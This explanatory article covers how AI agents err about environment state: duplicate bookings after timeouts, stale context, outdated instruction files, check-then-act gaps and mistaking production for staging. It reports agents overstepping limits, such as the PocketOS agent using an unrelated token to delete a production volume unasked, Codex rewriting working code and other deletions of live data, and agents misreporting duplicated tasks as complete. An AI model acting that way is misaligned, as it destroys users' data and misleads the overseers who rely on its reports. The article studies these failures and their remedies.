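A year later, some users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex lost their home folders, which hold their documents and settings. Willison (2026) quotes a July 2026 statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux about "a handful of reports" of GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleting files. In the most common case, the model tried to redefine HOME, the variable programs use to find the home folder, so that it pointed to a temporary directory, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This mostly happened when users had given Codex full access to the computer, without a sandbox or automatic review of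 its actions.

Sottiaux calls this "an honest mistake" and doesn't explain how the model got from the redefinition to the deletion. The redefinition may have expired before the deletion, since such changes often last for only one command. If an agent redefines HOME in one tool call and deletes the folder HOME points to in the next, the second call may use the original value. The agent would then be relying on a change it hadn't confirmed, and it could have caught the error by printing the variable just before the deletion. But the model may also have simply written the wrong path.

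### A booking that times out

A local action, such as creating a folder, has either succeeded or failed by the time the agent can check, but a request sent over a network may still be running. Suppose an agent books a train ticket and the connection times out. The request may have failed before it reached the booking system. It may have succeeded, with the confirmation lost on the way back. Or it may still be running, and the ticket will appear in a few minutes. If the agent sends the request again, the traveler gets a ticket in the first case but a duplicate in the other two.

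*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry as justified if the agent has proof that the first attempt ended without any effect and can't take effect later, or if the service guarantees that a repeated request won't create a second booking. By this rule, an agent that retries without either has made a mistake even if the first request turns out to have failed.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and deliberately disrupted their replies to test how agents handle such cases. A hidden ledger recorded every effect, so a double charge counted even if it was later refunded. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate for four models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MAI-Code 1.1 Flash. The last two columns compare a set of services where most don't accept request identifiers,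 a safeguard explained below, with a set where all do.

| What really happened | What the agent saw | Duplicates, few services accept identifiers | Duplicates, all services accept identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 9% | 4% |
| Done, but the server reported an error | Error | 21% | 6% |
| Half of a batch done | Timeout | 25% | 0% |
| Still running, done 90 seconds after the request | Timeout | 61% | 9% |
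| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% | 7% |

These are rates of duplication after a failure, and they don't measure how often real services fail in these ways. Users would often not learn of the duplicates. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate.

### Reading back the result

The obvious remedy is a read-after-write check, a probe made after a write to see whether the intended change is there. After the timeout, the agent opens the traveler's list of bookings. It moves on if the ticket is listed and books again if it isn't.

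Reading the list before retrying works well when the request has finished and the list is current. In the lost-reply case, Li's six strongest models nearly always did this, and they produced duplicates in only 0.5% of runs. Two weaker models produced duplicates in 18%. The instructions, which ended with a request to perform every action exactly once, prevented some duplicates. When Li removed that request, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% in the cases that an immediate read could have settled.

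However, many lists are not current. A search index or a "sent" folder may take minutes to show a new item. Among runs where a reply was lost and the agent read back before repeating the write, duplicates occurred in 13.4% of those where the service's listings lagged and 0.8% of those where they didn't. Even a current listing can become wrong as soon as another person changes the system.

A request that is still running causes more trouble, because the list can then mislead the agent even though it is correct. Suppose that after the timeout there is a 40% chance that the booking failed, a 40% chance that it succeeded and a 20% chance that it is still running (the figures are illustrative). The agent checks an up-to-date list and finds no ticket, which rules out the possibility that the booking had already succeeded. Failure is now twice as likely as a request that is still running, so there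 is a one-in-three chance that the first booking will still go through and that an agent that books again will buy two tickets.

Li found that agents often trust such a read too much. Li tested writes that timed out or returned an error even though they had taken effect or soon would. The strongest models duplicated the write in 28% to 31% of runs when the service offered a way to look up the result. When it offered none, they did so in only 13% of runs, because they usually asked a simulated human operator instead.

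A safeguard can increase duplicate writes. Li tested a program that automatically reads back the state before it lets an agent repeat a write, and tells the agent about this check. In runs with a request still in progress, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator 3% of the time with the program, down from 12% without it, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The program's read was no better than the model's own at detecting a request in progress.

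### Waiting before the retry

The agent can also wait before checking the list. Suppose 90% of running bookings finish within five minutes. If the agent waits that long and the list is still empty, the probabilities to compare are 0.40 for a failed booking and 0.02 for one still running, and the risk of a second ticket drops from 33% to about 5%.

How well this works depends on how long requests can stay in progress. When Li fixed the delay at 90 seconds, a program that waited 60 seconds before checking produced the effect exactly once in 43% of runs, and one that waited 120 seconds did so in 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a five-minute wait was enough in 67% of runs and a one-hour wait in 84%. Agents that chose their own waits timed them badly. With the 90-second delay, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute and then repeated the request created a duplicate.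 Nearly all of them were waiting for a lagging list to update, and timed the wait from the error. But the list could not show the booking until the request had finished, and the agents didn't know when that would be.

Li also proved that no amount of checking and waiting is sufficient unless the service sets a limit on how long a request can take. In terms of the train ticket, the argument runs as follows:

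1. Imagine an agent that always gets the traveler a ticket within ten minutes when the first request has failed. To do so, it must book again within those ten minutes.
2. Now imagine that the first request has not failed but is stuck, and will go through after eleven minutes.
3. For the first ten minutes, everything the agent can read is the same in both cases. It therefore books again in the second case too.
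4. A minute later the stuck request goes through, and the traveler has two tickets.

An agent that waits an hour instead of ten minutes before booking again can still buy a second ticket if the first request is delayed by more than an hour. An agent that never books again avoids the second ticket, but leaves the traveler without a ticket if the first request failed. If the service guarantees that no request can take effect after, say, two minutes, the agent can wait two minutes, plus however long the list takes to update, and then check the list to find out whether the first request succeeded. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

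### Request identifiers

The more dependable remedy is for the agent to attach a unique identifier, called an idempotency key, to its first attempt. The service stores the key, and if a second request arrives with the same one, it returns the result of the first instead of making another booking. The agent can then repeat the request until it gets an answer, whether the first attempt failed, succeeded or is still running.

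In Li's tests, agents repeated a slow request with its original identifier 432 times and never created a duplicate. When the first request had no identifier, 68% of the 56 repeats created a duplicate. In two other cases, the agent made up a new identifier for the retry, and both retries created duplicates. Liu and colleagues add that reusing an identifier prevents duplicates only if the operation and its details stay the same, and only while the service keeps its records, which was 24 hours in their test.

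Software can generate the identifier so that the model doesn't have to remember it. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute it from the action:

k = hash(agent, type of action, contents, time window)

A hash function always turns the same inputs into the same short code, so a retry normally gets the same identifier as the original. The time window lets the agent deliberately make an identical booking next week. But a retry just after the window ends gets a new identifier and is no longer protected against duplication, and two identical bookings that the user wants within one window are treated as one.

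A misleading label on an invalid identifier can also keep a model from reusing the valid one. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's models, a timed-out request and its original identifier. Luna reused the identifier in all 40 trials. When the prompt also included an invalid identifier labeled "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the original in only 10 of 40 trials, retried with the invalid one in 11, and left the matter unresolved in 19. When the invalid identifier was labeled "Alternative key string" instead, Luna reused the original in 39 of 40. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 made no errors with any label.

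The main limit of identifiers is that many services don't support them. For those services, Mansoor and colleagues use a read before each retry, and describe the remaining window for duplicates as small. Li's figure of 61% for requests still in progress suggests that the window is small only if such delays are rare. Even with an identifier, which guarantees a single booking, the agent still has to read the result to check that it booked the right train.

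### A hidden variable in AGIBenchmark

Agents need these remedies only if they notice that an effect is in doubt. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, released in November 2026, test whether they do. The benchmark has 24 tasks, and 12 of them require a change to a simulated system, such as a booking, a refund or a purchase order. In these 12, the first attempt at the change returns a vague status such as "submitted" or "pending", with a message that the result is not yet confirmed. A hidden variable w decides whether the change took place:

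s′ = F(s, u, w)

The environment state is s before the agent's action u and s′ afterwards. The agent never sees w, and the reply is identical for both values of w. Each model performs each task twice, once with each value.

In one task, a traveler needs a train to a conference in the fictional town of Calderford, a hotel and a new return connection. The agent books the outbound train, and the system replies that it has passed the request to the operator, which does not confirm that the booking took effect. Booking again could leave the traveler with two outbound tickets, while moving on could leave her with none, and either outcome fails the task. The agent can check with a tool that lists her bookings and the result of every request. A scoring program then inspects the final bookings and ignores the agent's description of them.

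Zhu and colleagues ran 15 open-weight models, and compared the results with runs of the same 12 tasks in which the system replied normally:

| Reply to the first attempt | Did the change take effect? | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | 70 of 180 (39%) |
| Vague | Yes | 67 of 180 (37%) |
| Vague | No | 14 of 180 (8%) |

The agents received a vague reply in 310 runs. They looked up the result first in 63 of these and retried first in 12. In the other 235, they neither successfully looked up the result nor successfully tried again, and 214 of these 235 runs ended with the agent submitting its work as finished. The agents succeeded in 52 of the 119 unchecked runs where the change had taken effect and in none of the 116 where it had not, so the successes were a matter of luck. If the benchmark had included only cases where the change took effect, the vague reply would have seemed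 almost harmless.

Agents also often failed after looking up the result. When the change had not taken effect, agents looked first in 30 runs. Only 14 runs of this kind succeeded in total, so at least 16 of those 30 failed. Many of the models were weak to begin with, and three of the 15 completed none of the 24 tasks under normal conditions. But even the strongest, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model, completed 11 of the 12 tasks with normal replies and only 11 of 24 runs with vague ones.

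These results are much worse than Li's, where the strongest models almost always checked after a timeout. One possible explanation is that Zhu and colleagues used only models small enough to run on a single laptop or graphics card. Another is that a timeout suggests a problem, while "submitted" is easy to take for success, even with a warning attached. Neither study separates these explanations, because Zhu and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models and Li didn't test vague replies. AGIBenchmark is also easier than Li's test in one respect, because its hidden variable has only two values and no request is ever still running, so checking the right list once always reveals the answer.

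## Observations that have gone out of date

An agent can read a fact correctly and be wrong about it ten minutes later, because the environment keeps changing after the agent looks. A belief that has become outdated in this way is called stale state.

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give a definition that a program can test. Suppose an agent reads a resource R, such as a file, at step i and receives the observation oᵢ. At a later step j:

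oᵢ is stale if oᵢ is still in the context and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

Here readⱼ(R) is what the agent would receive if it read R again at step j. Under this test, any difference makes the observation stale, whether or not the difference matters. For example, if a program adds a line to a log file that the agent has read, the observation is stale even if the agent only needed the first line.

Information can be out of date for several reasons:

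- Another person or program changed the environment. A colleague opens a file in the old project folder after the agent has checked that nobody is using it.
- The agent changed it. The agent rewrites a function and later relies on the old version, which is still in its context.
- The source was already out of date. The agent reads a wiki page that was accurate two years ago.

When a colleague or the agent changes something the agent has already read, reading it again corrects the agent's outdated belief. Rereading an outdated wiki page doesn't help, because the text is still the same. The agent's observation of that page isn't stale by the definition above, because it matches the page, even though the page is wrong about the world.

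Amazon said that in one recent incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company was responding to a Financial Times report, covered by Fortune (2026) in March, that linked outages on its shopping site to AI tools. It said none of the other recent incidents involved such a tool. Amazon's statement doesn't describe the wiki page, so it is unclear whether anything on the page would have revealed its age.

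Search tools can also return outdated material. Many coding agents look up functions in an index that a separate program updates after each edit. Shi (2026), in *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment*, renamed a function and queried three of these search tools before their indexes had updated. In all 30 trials of each, two of the tools returned the new text of the code with a link to the function's old name, a combination that had never existed in the code. An agent that receives this may try to repair a broken link that doesn't exist in the code. Shi's own tool either waits or returns an answer that is entirely old or entirely new, and it produced no mixtures in 30 trials.

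### A free-shipping threshold that changed

Liu and colleagues demonstrate the problem using an agent that maintains an online shop's code. The agent reads a configuration file and sees that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When a user asks whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent says no, because the threshold in its context is still 100.

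To measure how often agents make this mistake, the researchers built 40 tasks from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from several documents. Each task worked as follows:

1. The researchers saved the documents as files and altered a fact that the answer depended on, such as a date or a name.
2. The agent read the file, and the altered fact entered its context.
3. A program restored the original file.
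4. The agent answered the question, and the researchers compared its answer with the correct answer for the restored file.

The paper compares three ways of helping the agent. The first is an alert that a file has changed. The second is a comparison tool that displays the old and new text, which the agent must use before answering. The third is the paper's own system, Concord, which corrects the context directly.

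| Correct answers out of 40 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Comparison tool | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| No change to the files | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Agents without help may have relied on stale readings even more often than these scores suggest. HotpotQA's questions come from Wikipedia, so the models could have known some of the original answers from training.

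The alert helped mainly when it led the agent to look again. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 tasks where it read a file after an alert, and in 6 of the 22 where it did not.

Concord records which part of which file each observation came from. When a file changes, it finds the observations that depend on the changed part. If the change is small, it replaces the old text in the context with the new text. Otherwise it removes the old text and requires the agent to read the file again. Across the three models, Concord used 46.4% fewer tokens than the comparison tool.

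The perfect scores come from a narrow test in which a relevant file changed in every task, so they don't measure how often files change during ordinary work. The prototype also detects only changes made through one editing command, so it would miss a new threshold that a colleague saved to the shop's configuration file from a text editor. Concord also doesn't correct conclusions the agent has already drawn. If the agent had written "an order of 60 pays for shipping" in its plan, that line would remain after Concord had corrected the threshold.

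### Readings that the agent's own edits falsify

A coding agent's own edits make many of its earlier observations out of date. In *StateTape*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 403 moments when Claude Code was about to edit a program. By their count, earlier edits had made about 53% of the text in its context outdated.

The StateTape system keeps a map of the program's functions and the calls between them. After each edit, it compares the new map with the old one and marks every earlier reading that includes a function whose text changed or one that gained or lost a call to another function. A small model then decides whether to refresh each marked reading, replace it with a short note, prompt the agent to rerun a test, or keep the reading as it is.

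The map can reveal changes that a text comparison would miss. Suppose the agent has read a function called "read_config", which opens a file with another function, "load". The agent then edits a line elsewhere, so that "load" now refers to a function for another file format. "read_config" now behaves differently, though its text is unchanged. If the agent had read only the lines of "read_config", Concord would find nothing to correct.

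On SWE-EVO, a benchmark of 48 long programming tasks, StateTape helped each of six agents solve two or three more tasks. Some of that gain may come from another of its features, which fetches code that the agent hasn't read but will need for its next edit. StateTape assumes that only the agent's own edits can make a reading stale, so it would not mark a reading that a colleague's edit had made stale.

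### Instruction files that no longer match the code

Many software projects contain an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that coding agents load at the start of every session. Developers often change the code and forget to update the file. Treude and Baltes (2026) ran an automatic checker on 356 public repositories for *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*. In 23.0% of them, it flagged at least one reference as pointing to code that no longer existed. This is a rough estimate, because only 32 of 50 flagged references turned out to be outdated when inspected, and the checker couldn't detect outdated references that developers had added after the file's first version.

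In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested what agents do when a project's instruction file conflicts with its code. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code followed another. For example, the file might call for progress messages with `print` while the code used `logging`. Each convention appeared in the file for some projects and in the code for others, so an agent's general preference for `logging` couldn't explain the result. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature to each project. Each feature required four or five choices between conventions.

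Of the 720 choices, 90.1% followed the file and 4.2% followed the existing code. Claude Code named the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs followed the file. This differs from overlooking the state, because the agent had noticed the contradiction and chose the file. In one reply, it listed the existing modules as violating the instructions.

Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs, it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

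Xu and Wu repeated the experiment with one sentence added to the user's personal instruction file, which the agent loads for every project. Under this instruction, the agent should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when the documentation and the code disagree, and list each inconsistency in its final reply.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
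| Codex's choices that followed the code | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| All choices that followed the code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 160 | 0 of 160 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 89.4% | 100% |

Xu and Wu attribute the original behavior to agents receiving the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions, so that commands in a malicious web page can't take control of an agent.

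This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Explicitly telling an agent to follow the code would probably change its choices, whatever had originally caused them. Claude Code also followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about how to store money and configuration settings, so the ranking of sources can't be the only influence. A better test would present the same conventions once as an instruction and once as tool output.

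### A wrong description or a valid instruction

The added sentence assumes that the code is right, but sometimes the instruction file is right instead. Suppose a team decides to replace `logging` with `print`. It adds "Use print() for progress messages" to the instruction file and plans to convert the old code later. Another team moved from `print` to `logging` last year and forgot to delete the same line. An agent opening either project now finds the same file and the same code, even though the line is a valid instruction to change the first team's code and a false description of the second team's.

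Xu and Wu scored every file as outdated, so their 91.4% measures how reliably the sentence works when the code is the better guide. In the first team's project, the same choices would be mistakes. Codex's rewrites are harder to defend either way, because the user had asked for a new feature and the rewrites broke working code.

Xu and Wu suggest that models should learn to separate rules from descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and untested code doesn't make it false. "We use print for progress messages" is a description that an agent can check. "Use print() for progress messages" could be either a rule or a description.

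The project's history may help resolve a conflict between an instruction file and the code. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, an instruction file for agents still listed version 18 for 13 days. An agent that compared the dates would have seen that the code changed after someone wrote the line. Dates aren't conclusive, though, because a line older than the code may be obsolete, or the newer code may violate a rule that the team still wants. If the history doesn't settle the matter, someone on the team has to. The second half of Xu and Wu's sentence helps by bringing the conflict to a person's attention.

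A team can also delete a file that may be out of date. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents working code that demonstrated good conventions, along with a correct written standard, no standard, or an outdated one that required worse code. Agents wrote the better form in 100% of their choices with the correct standard, 33% with no standard and 0% with the outdated one. By these figures, a standard is worth keeping if the chance that it is still correct is greater than about one in three. This is a rough guide from one set of tasks, but it suggests that a team shouldn't delete a file merely because it is old.

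### The gap between checking and acting

Rereading a shared resource just before writing to it is an obvious precaution, but the resource can still change between the read and the write. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) applied the term to language-model agents. The gap is long for agents because the model needs time to choose its next action. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) measured an average of 6.51 seconds between observation and action on ten desktop tasks.

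Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give the example of an agent allowed to spend up to $600 on a ticket. The agent sees a price of $500, the price rises to $700 while the model is working, and the agent buys the ticket anyway. Their program watches the page and cancels the purchase if the page changes before the click. This reduces the gap between the last check and the click from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. They acknowledge that software on the user's side can't remove the gap entirely, because the website can still change after the last check.

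Updating a target just before the agent acts can greatly reduce errors from out-of-date observations. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, had an agent click on a moving balloon. At higher speeds, the agent always missed when it aimed at the balloon's original position. When the program sending the clicks updated the target just before each one, the agent always hit the balloon, although the model took just as long to respond. The program cannot correct the target after it has sent the click.

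The remaining gap matters if, for example, the manager asks an agent to raise the shop's free-shipping threshold by 10 while a colleague is lowering it to 50. The shop's settings service gives every saved value a version number.

| Time | Event | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | The agent reads the threshold | 100, version 7 |
| 10:00:06.0 | The agent reads it again, just before writing | 100, version 7 |
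| 10:00:06.1 | The colleague saves a new threshold | 50, version 8 |
| 10:00:06.2 | The agent's request to save 110 arrives | Depends on the type of write |

With an ordinary write, the service stores 110, and the colleague's change is lost. The second read shortened the gap between reading and writing from 6.2 seconds to 0.2, but the change fell within those 0.2 seconds. A third read wouldn't prevent this, since the colleague could save the new value just after it.

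A conditional write prevents the agent from overwriting a change it hasn't seen. The agent requests that the service save a threshold of 110 only if the stored version is still 7. The service checks the version and saves the value in one indivisible step, so nobody can change the threshold in between. Here the version is already 8, so the service rejects the write. The agent can then read the new value of 50 and reconsider.

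### What a conditional write protects

Conditional writes are much older than AI agents. *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014) describes them as a way to prevent "lost updates" on the web. But servers don't have to support the condition, as Thomson (2025) confirmed on the web standard's mailing list. A service that ignores the condition may carry out the write anyway, so an agent needs to know that the service supports it.

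Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared these methods on 16 database operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. In one experiment, they made changes inside the gap, some harmless and others that made the planned write unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe writes, as a share of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% |
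| Read again, then write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Write only if the version is unchanged | 0% | 80% |
| Write only if the listed safety conditions still hold | 0% | 0% |

Reading again just before writing prevented none of the unsafe writes, because each change came after the read. When other programs made changes at random moments, which is more natural, reading again left at most 0.2% of writes unsafe, compared with up to 66.0% without a check. A last-moment read is therefore well worth doing if a service doesn't support conditional writes, though even a small remaining risk may be too high for an irreversible deletion.

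A version check also blocks many safe writes. A routine audit note, for example, can change a record's version without affecting whether the agent may use the record. Checking the relevant facts directly avoids this problem, but it is reliable only if the designers have listed all of them. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers missing from their list, and the direct check let all five through. The version check stopped the three that altered the record itself but missed the two that involved changes elsewhere, such as a new job that had started to depend on the file the agent was about to delete. A version check on the old project folder has the same weakness, since a nightly report can start using the folder without changing anything inside it.

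The program that runs the agent should store the version number, because models sometimes copy it incorrectly. If the agent reads version 7 but writes "8" in its request, and someone else's change then raises the version to 8, the service accepts the outdated write because the numbers match. When Zheng and colleagues relied on version numbers supplied by three small models, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the program supplied the numbers it had recorded.

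An agent also has to respond sensibly to a refusal. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system that returns the file's current content and a list of changes whenever it refuses a write. *CoAgent* (2026) describes one that only warns the agent of a possible conflict and lets it continue if it decides the change doesn't affect its plan. This would avoid many unnecessary refusals, but it depends on the agent's judgment.

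Small models often retry when they shouldn't after a refusal. In a further test by Zheng and colleagues, every retry would have been unsafe. Four small models still retried in 48.2% of cases when the refusal message contained only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried in 1.6% of cases when it contained the current record and the safety condition that had failed. A version check alone can't stop such a retry once the agent has read the new version, because the version numbers match again. The check guarantees that the agent has received the latest record, but the agent may still ignore its contents.

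## Mistaking which system the agent is working on

An agent can check that a record is current, change it and confirm the change, and still do harm because the record is in the wrong database. Version checks and read-after-write checks don't reveal which system the agent is working on. They compare facts within one system, so they pass just as easily in production as in a test copy.

Environment identity is the fact of which system an agent's commands reach. Agents have confused systems in three main ways:

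- Test and production: companies usually try out changes in a test system, often called staging, before making them in production, the system their customers use.
- Copy and original: a backup or mirror holds the same files as the original, often under the same names.
- Simulation and reality: developers test agents on imitation websites, companies and networks, where a destructive action affects nobody.

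### One belief behind every action

An agent that mistakes production for staging misjudges every write it makes. Emptying the customer table, for example, is routine cleanup in staging but a disaster in production, even though the command and the reply are identical. Most false beliefs about an environment affect only a few actions. An agent with an outdated free-shipping threshold gives wrong answers about shipping but can still process refunds.

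In a POMDP, we can write the state as a pair, s = (m, x), where m is the system the agent is working on and x is what that system contains. When the agent writes to a system, the reward R depends heavily on m. But the observation probability O may hardly depend on m, because developers make staging resemble production so that faults appear in staging first. An agent learns less about m from ordinary work as this resemblance gets closer.

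Suppose an agent starts with a 5% probability that it is in production (the figures are illustrative). It opens the customer table and finds realistic names and orders. It would always see these in production, but it would also see them in staging 90% of the time, because staging often contains copied data. The probability of production therefore rises only to 5.5%. Finding nine more realistic tables barely changes this, because if someone copied the data, all ten tables would look realistic. The agent then asks the hosting service which environment the database belongs to, and the service returns "production". If such labels are right 99% of the time, the probability rises to about 85%.

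### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage their reservations. The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*:

1. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with login details.
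2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. To do this it needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to manage web domains.
4. It sent Railway one request containing the token and the volume's identifier. Nine seconds later the volume was gone, and the production database with it.

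The next morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars, and the businesses had no record of them. Crane restored a backup that was three months old. Railway then recovered the lost data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Early accounts such as the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) predate the recovery and forecast weeks of manual reconstruction.

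The agent later said that it had taken the volume for a staging volume and guessed that deleting it would affect only staging. This was an assumed state, since no observation supported it. The request could not have revealed the mistake, because it identified the volume by a code beginning "3d2c42fb" and didn't name an environment. It is unclear whether the volume belonged to production alone or was shared with staging, but deleting it would destroy production data in either case.

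Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, writes that PocketOS used the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment, while Crane says that the task was in staging. Both can be true, because "staging" described the task, but the token also worked in production. Once the agent used that token, its commands could reach production, and nothing in its context indicated this. Whether it should have looked for a token at all is a separate question about permission.

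### Reads that would have exposed the error

Several read actions were probably available before the deletion. The results below are inferences from the accounts by Crane and Railway:

| Read action | What it would probably have shown |
|---|---|
| Look up the volume's identifier at Railway | The volume holds production data |
| Look up which volume the staging database uses | A different volume, or one that production also uses |
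| Check what the token gives access to | Every project and environment in the account |
| Read Railway's documentation on volumes | Wiping a volume also deletes its backups |
| Look at the newest reservations twice, a few minutes apart | New reservations from real customers |

Looking up the identifier is the most direct check, because it identifies the volume without guessing from its contents. The newest reservations are also good evidence, since an ordinary test copy doesn't receive new customers, although some companies continuously copy live data to staging. The token's access and the documentation don't identify the volume, but the agent could have learned from them that nothing confined the deletion to staging and that a mistake could be very hard to undo.

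The credential mismatch may also have been a clue. Credentials can fail for many reasons, including belonging to a different environment. Crane doesn't say what caused the mismatch, so we can't tell whether it pointed to the error.

### Railway's share of the blame

Crane puts much of the blame on Railway, beginning with the token. He writes that Railway's tokens had no restrictions and that customers had requested restrictions for years. Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, including one for a single project and environment. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. None of the three kinds of token he describes limits its holder to one operation, such as changing domains, so that part of Crane's complaint stands.

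If the token had worked only in staging, the agent's guess would have been harmless. Railway would have rejected a request to delete a production volume, and the agent would have learned of its mistake from the error message.

Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard, but no time to undo one that a program requested directly, which made the mistake worse. The deletion also affected the backups. Crane says that Railway stored them in the same volume. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests and to backups.

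Both men have a stake in the matter, as Crane had contacted lawyers and Abdelwahab was writing on Railway's own blog. But they agree that one request with an overly powerful token could immediately delete a production database, and that the agent sent that request on its own initiative. Better infrastructure would have limited the damage, but it would not have made the agent's belief more accurate.

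### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed, hadn't checked whether environments shared the volume's identifier, and hadn't read Railway's documentation. It also quoted rules from its instructions and admitted to breaking them. Crane presents the reply as a written confession.

Parts of the statement are easy to verify, because a log of tool calls would show whether the agent looked up the volume or opened the documentation. But "I guessed" describes a thought process, and the model wrote it after the deletion, in reply to a question that already implied a serious mistake. Given the rules, the outcome and the question, a model could produce a similar admission regardless of what led to the deletion.

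Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much a model's answers about its authorization can depend on the question. During a test exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had acted on a real company's website. Researchers later stopped a log of the run at various points and asked the model whether it had authorization. It answered yes in 75% of samples. When they asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission.

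The PocketOS statement is therefore useful as a list of reads the agent should have made, but it is weak evidence of how the agent reasoned. The agent may have wrongly believed that the volume belonged to staging, or it may never have considered which environment the volume belonged to.

### A disposable database and a linked copy

In July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the production database of a personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells the post in Russian. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages database structure, to compare two versions of that structure. Prisma does this with a "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds from a record of past changes. The agent gave Prisma the address of the production database as the address of the shadow database.

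Prisma reset all 22 tables. Two of them disappeared completely because the record of past changes was outdated and didn't include them. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources.

A program that sorted commands by name might have treated "migrate diff" as a read, because the name suggests a harmless comparison. The command became destructive because one setting designated production as the shadow database, which Prisma empties. Antipov concludes that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. The agent may instead have known which database it was using but not that Prisma would empty it. Ordinary code could catch either mistake by refusing to run the command when the shadow address matches the production address.

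Two months later, an agent confused a copy with the original. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror copy of a project on Windows. The existing script couldn't do this, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. These led to the live project, and the script followed them.

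The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions in 103 seconds. The developer attributed 7,332 of them to the mirror and 48,218 (about 87%) to the live project. The deletions also damaged the local version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. Nobody has independently confirmed these figures, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the Reddit post behind them no longer exists.

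SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent treated the links as real folders. The agent had correctly identified the top-level folder as a copy, but links a few levels down led to the original. Listing the copy's contents might not have helped, because a program that follows links shows the original's files as if they were in the copy. The agent needed to get each folder's actual location from Windows and skip any folder outside the copy.

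That August, another agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*.

### Anthropic's simulations with a live connection

During cybersecurity exercises at Anthropic, some models got a false belief about their environment from their instructions. In these exercises, a model must find a hidden piece of text in the systems of a fictional company. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made the internet available, and the models went on to act on real systems outside the exercise.

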